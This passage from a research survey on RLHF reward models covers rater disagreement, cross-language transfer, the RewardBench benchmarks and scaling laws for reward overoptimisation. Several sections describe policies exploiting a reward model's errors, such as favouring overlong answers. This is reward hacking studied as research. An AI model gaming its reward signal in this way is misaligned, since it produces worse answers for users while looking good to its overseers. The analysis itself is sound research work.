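This may be what happened when Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a reward model on the code preferences alone. On a coding test that counted only correctness, it scored 54.8%, while a model trained only on questions about science, technology and mathematics scored 66.7%. That test has 42 pairs, so the difference is five answers. On the code section of a second test, the gap was smaller, with the code model at 65.5% and the other at 68.5%. Across all subjects on the second test, the code model did better than any other on pairs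 where the correct answer was also longer or more elaborately formatted (94.0%), but got only 52.2% where the wrong answer was, which fits the same explanation. A model can be marked wrong for following its own annotators' rules, as with the enzyme names in the 2007 parsing contest.

Raters can also differ when they work from largely the same guidelines. One company supplied NVIDIA's raters for English and another those for the other languages. The first group mostly rated one answer clearly better, while the second more often gave ratings near a tie. Padding the wrong answer lowered the accuracy of a reward model trained on the English ratings from 84.6% to 59.8%, but lowered that of a model trained on the multilingual ratings only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A model trained on all the data scored lower than either of these two on one of the main tests. The prompts and languages differed as well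 as the raters, so the cause of these differences is uncertain.

### How much raters disagree

Ideally, two groups of raters would judge the same pairs. Published agreement figures rarely come from such a comparison, and some are hard to interpret. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89, close to perfect agreement, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after discarding outlying ratings and removing pairs on which even the three closest raters strongly disagreed. They did this to improve quality, and probably removed many careless ratings. They also removed pairs on which careful people want different things, so the high kappa is not evidence that such pairs are rare.

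*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several preference datasets with an independent reward model. The model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer. The paper treats many of the disagreements as possible labelling errors, but the reward model may have been wrong, or its own training labels may have been based on different criteria. Dropping the pairs it disagreed on would make a dataset more consistent with that reward model, but not necessarily better.

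*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sought disagreement. It recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants and encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the participants came from 75 countries and that each first described how an AI system should behave, then rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants wrote their own prompts, so their ratings reflect differences in both taste and subject. The data are therefore better suited to learning what one person likes than to measuring how often two people would choose differently.

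*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Its developers found that a language model's usual answers to a prompt are too similar to reveal many differences in preference, so they generated sets of answers that varied more. If both answers in a pair have the same tone and politics, raters who disagree about tone and politics may still agree about the pair.

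### Preferences across languages

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that preferences carry over between languages. The researchers used human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained a reward model on the ratings in one language, then used it to improve a language model that wrote in another. They did the same with chatbot conversations in English, Spanish and Russian.

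For some of the language pairs, native or advanced speakers of the target language compared the language model's answers from before and after preference training. In the best cases, they preferred the answers from after training more than 70% of the time. These judgements were new, so the result does not depend on assuming that preferences survive translation. With only 100 to 250 comparisons per language pair, the exact percentages are uncertain.

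Wu's team also tried translating the training data, which had worked about as well as DIAL on Reddit answers. Here, reusing the original reward model did slightly better, winning 58.8% of comparisons judged by a language model, while translation won 57.5%. Sometimes a reward model from another language even beat one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns accidental preferences for particular words, which a policy writing in another language rarely uses and so cannot exploit. They found only weak support for this. The reward models' scores were slightly easier to predict from individual words in their own language than in others.

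The preferences that transferred may have been fairly simple. The chatbot reward models were sometimes less accurate than a rule based only on length, and their choices matched the rule's on 72.6% of pairs, more than their accuracy alone would explain. A rule based on length works much the same way in Spanish as in English. The experiment also compared improved answers with unimproved ones, so it shows that a reward model from another language is better than none, but not that it has learned local preferences.

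*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on translated pairs in 23 languages and found that they did significantly worse outside English, especially in languages with few resources. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the benchmark's text as having the same meaning in every language. This makes the benchmark useful for finding models that don't understand a language well, but, like DIAL's translated tests, it can't show whether local readers would choose differently.

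The gap on such tests seems to be closing, at least for widely used languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters beats the models in the original M-RewardBench study. Less common languages remain harder. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages. Its proposed remedy is to include a few examples in the model's prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found inconsistent scores across most prompt languages, and suggests that each model may favour the language that dominated its pretraining. These are mainly problems of input shift, and more text in those languages should help.

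Some conventions have no equivalent in English. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Japanese and Korean, where the right level of politeness depends on who is speaking to whom. English preference data for training a reward model includes respectful and disrespectful answers, but never a choice between two correct Korean answers that differ only in their verb endings. The survey recommends separating criteria such as factual accuracy, which can be the same everywhere, from criteria such as formality, which need a local version.

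Only new judgements from speakers of the language can show whether a model has learned those local versions. *MENLO* (2025) collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, in which people judged how closely answers resembled a native speaker's. Language-model judges did worse than human annotators. Training them on such judgements helped substantially, but some differences from the annotators remained. The annotators agreed well with one another, which suggests that these conventions are regular enough to learn from local labels. *CRISP* (2026) trains a reward model for situations where the cultural norm is unstated. It starts from evidence that good general scores do not always carry over to preferences that depend on culture.

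People may share a core of preferences, such as wanting accurate and relevant answers, that a reward model can learn from almost any competent raters. The success of Wu and colleagues supports this reading, as does the fairly good transfer between some of the harmlessness datasets. But such transfer may mostly reflect easy choices, with the rest depending on local conventions. Both readings can be true. A bad summary is bad in Turkish and in German, but when both answers are accurate and complete, the choice between them depends more on tone, length and manners. As language models improve, more comparisons will probably be between answers like these.

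Researchers could fairly easily measure how much the labelling rule changes between two languages. They would ask speakers of each language to judge the same pairs, in translation, and compare agreement between the groups with agreement within them. In the summary data that Wu and colleagues used, two English raters agreed 63% of the time and two Spanish raters 67%. If an English and a Spanish rater also agreed about 65% of the time, there would be little sign that the rule differed. If they agreed only 55% of the time, and a check showed the translations were good, a developer would need Spanish preferences.

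## Reward-model test scores and the effects of optimising against them

A developer who can't collect preferences in a new domain may choose someone else's reward model by its benchmark score. That score usually measures accuracy on fixed sets of answers, but the developer wants to know how good a policy the reward model will produce. Accuracy and policy quality are related, but only loosely when the policy is trained by reinforcement learning.

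### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the most widely used reward-model test. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing would get 50%. Many rejected answers have a definite fault, such as a bug in a program. Four sections cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section reuses older preference datasets and counts half as much towards the overall score, partly because its labels are noisy.

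Some sections left little room for improvement from the start. The best open model in the paper, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on hard chat. All but two of the top 20 models scored below 66 on hard chat. A year later, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model with only 3 billion parameters that scored 90.9. The two overall scores may not be strictly comparable, since some later papers leave out the older datasets. Without those datasets, ArmoRM's average would be 90.8.

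*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, and in most sections the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on judging whether answers stayed on topic, but only 66.3% on judging whether they followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

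Part of that fall comes from the format. To pick the right answer out of four, a reward model has to score it above each of the other three. If the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will succeed 0.9³ of the time, or about 73%. Mistakes on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the real effect is smaller, but harder questions would still explain only part of a 20-point drop.

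Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the first benchmark, which would be another case of using the test labels to choose settings.

One section, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests on both benchmarks but drops this section because its judges only pick a best answer.

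Another benchmark, reWordBench (2025), changes the wording of test items while keeping their meaning. Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. This fits the earlier finding that rewriting the UltraFeedback answers lowered the accuracy of explicit reward models by nearly nine points.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions on mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

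Reward-model accuracy predicts the results of optimisation less well for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N selection. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, then measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it optimised a substitute instead of the standard. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

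Testing a reward model in the target domain did not always help predict results there. With best-of-N selection, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with mathematics results. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15, perhaps because the policy trained on all kinds of prompts at once and training on one kind affected results on others. The PPO correlation also weakened as Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the prompts used to measure accuracy. Their reward models differed only in the number of random label errors in their training data, so these correlations may not hold for reward models with different systematic biases.

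Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, evaluated reward models by having people judge the policies trained with them. They had nine reward models that did well on RewardBench each rank 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of rankings, and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

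The best policy scored 1216 and the untrained model 1178, which means the best policy would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, but the differences were within the margin of error. Among these reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. All nine came from near the top of the benchmark's ranking and differed little, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark was useless.

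Accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena was a better predictor. The correlation was highest, at up to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. If so, a developer moving a reward model has good reason to check its worst subject. But they compared many measures against only nine outcomes, so the best correlation would probably be lower on new reward models. The votes used to measure accuracy also came from the same website as the votes used to judge the policies.

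Above a certain level, higher reward-model accuracy may do little to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models that were well matched to the policy raised it to about the DPO score, even though their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

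An implicit reward model can have near-perfect accuracy while the policy is useless. Comparing explicit and implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues trained an implicit one to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never produced a correct route when asked to write one. The implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability. If training makes a correct route a thousand times more likely, from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the reward rises a lot but the policy still won't produce the route.

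### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues looked for a property that would predict training results better than accuracy. They studied reward variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread over the answers that a particular policy tends to give:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.0001 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the better answer much more strongly with the second model, so the policy learns faster.

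Multiplying every score by a constant would help the first model only if its scores were too close together everywhere. A reward model can instead give widely spaced scores to answers the policy never generates and nearly equal scores to those it does generate. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

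To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true standard and trained five reward models on its labels. The models differed in how many training prompts came with answers from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |
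| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Reward variance | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

They also made a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers very similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. A policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, and the experiment covers only a few reward models, so it shows that accuracy can be misleading but doesn't establish that this is usual.

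Accuracy matters as well as variance. Among four public reward models, optimising against the one with the highest variance raised its score the most but did not produce the best policy, because its scores were often wrong. The best of the four also depended on the starting policy, which a benchmark cannot show if it gives each reward model a single score.

### A shift that training creates

Training a policy against a reward model changes the text that the reward model has to score, whereas training a parser on news doesn't change what people write on the web. The policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that it overrates, so its inputs tend to shift towards answers it scores too highly.

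A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the damage done by optimising against it. Suppose a policy can give 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt, and the reward model ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst one first. The reward model still ranks 99.8% of the pairs correctly. Best-of-16 selection would choose the worst answer about 1.6% of the time, and a policy trained for long enough by reinforcement learning would give it nearly every time.

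In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

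They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and took the square root:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

If the policy has not changed, $d$ is 0. For best-of-N selection, $D$ is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The gain in true reward closely followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

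$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it is lost. They have to be estimated separately for each method and reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives these values:

| Answers to choose from (N) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
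| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 (the peak) |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Nobody could select from 200 billion answers, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, so with these coefficients the decline would never occur in practice. A worse reward model has a larger β. With β = 0.25, the peak is at $d$ = 2, which takes only about 150 answers to reach.

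For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at $d$ = 2.7, and true reward is back to its starting level at $d$ = 7.4. These distances are not comparable with those for best-of-N selection, because reinforcement learning changes the policy in many ways that don't affect the reward. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

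Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why true reward falls behind the reward model's score. The first is noise in the score. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real. Such noise slows the improvement but never reverses it, so they attribute the decline in true reward mainly to the second reason, answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher even when they become far too long.

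Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace true reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm may have no special significance. Correcting for length during training did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

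The developer can limit the domain shift by stopping training before the policy has moved too far. Someone adapting a parser from newspaper text to the web lacks this advantage, because they cannot change how much the two kinds of text differ.

### Limits, fresh labels and ensembles

Developers usually limit how far the policy moves from the starting policy by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

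Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how large the KL limit should be for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, true quality varies between answers with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all possible answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

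$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Past a certain point, raising the limit helps only if the developer also collects more comparisons. The paper recommends increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by only about 2.3. More data also has sharply diminishing returns. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data part of the bound by 37%.

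They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and training small reward models on its labels. As the number of comparisons grew, the highest true reward that best-of-N selection could reach followed the predicted curve closely (R² = 0.99 for the smallest model). A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, but the predicted curve fitted the two larger models better. The results also followed the predicted shape when about a third of the labels were wrong. However, the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train one. The bound also levels off where Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, so it can't show how much harm setting the limit too high would do.

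Collecting fresh labels on the policy's current answers deals with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain in true reward increases by $\beta d \log k$. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and $d$ = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.4 to 3.2. They did not test this estimate, and expected it to fail when the rounds become very short. Collecting fresh labels in this way also wouldn't reduce the loss due to noise.

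Razin and colleagues provide some experimental support with reward models they trained on the starting policy's answers. Replacing all the UltraFeedback answers with the policy's raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 13 points. Replacing three quarters gave nearly the same benefit and lowered UltraFeedback accuracy by only three points. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation. Training a reward model on the policy's answers is ordinary supervised adaptation, with those answers as the target domain. The labels were collected before the policy was trained, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer would need to replace them.

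An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. If two models score an answer 8 and a third scores it 2, the policy receives a reward of 2, so training is unlikely to make that answer more common. Aouad and colleagues cite research showing that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation, including work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who concluded that they do not eliminate it. An ensemble can only catch mistakes that its members don't all make. If every member learned from the same raters that long answers are better, they would all overrate the same long answers, just as the three models in tri-training couldn't correct an error they shared. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles could also make low reward variance less likely.

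### Changing domain and optimising together

Gao's formula suggests how a change of domain could make overoptimisation worse. Suppose a reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.1 in its own domain, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.25 in a new one. These numbers are invented, but both changes are plausible if the reward model is noisier on the new prompts and less reliable on unusual answers.

| Gain in true reward | Original domain | New domain | Share lost |
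|---|---|---|---|
| Light optimisation (d = 1, N of about 6) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Heavy optimisation (d = 3, N of about 22,000) | 2.10 | 0.15 | 93% |

A developer who tested the reward model in the new domain with only a few answers per prompt would see a moderate loss, and might then use a KL limit that had worked in the original domain, losing most of the benefit. The theory by Aouad and colleagues also implies a lower KL limit in a new domain, because fewer of the training comparisons involve relevant answers, so $p$ is smaller. If $p$ dropped from 1 to 0.01, the recommended KL limit for 300,000 comparisons would fall from about 12.6 to 8. Neither calculation accounts for target raters who want something different. If they would reverse many of the choices, even light optimisation could make the answers worse.

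The closest experimental evidence comes from the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. The policy did significantly worse when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from those used for PPO. It did worse still when the reward model and the policy started from different language models, even related ones. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not improve the policy at all. Best-of-N selection with the same policy did not break down in this way. This is consistent with a mismatch doing more damage under heavier optimisation, but PPO and best-of-N selection also differ in other ways.

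Wu and colleagues got more encouraging results across languages, but they compared answers only from before and after training, so they could not tell whether quality had peaked earlier. None of these studies measures true reward at increasing distances for the same reward model in both its original domain and a new one. Those measurements would show whether α, β or both change. Gao's method of using a large reward model as the standard would require fairly few resources, but it would assume that one standard is right for both domains.

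For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend using the training recipe of the reward model with the highest benchmark score to build a new one suited to the developer's own policy and prompts, rather than simply downloading that model.
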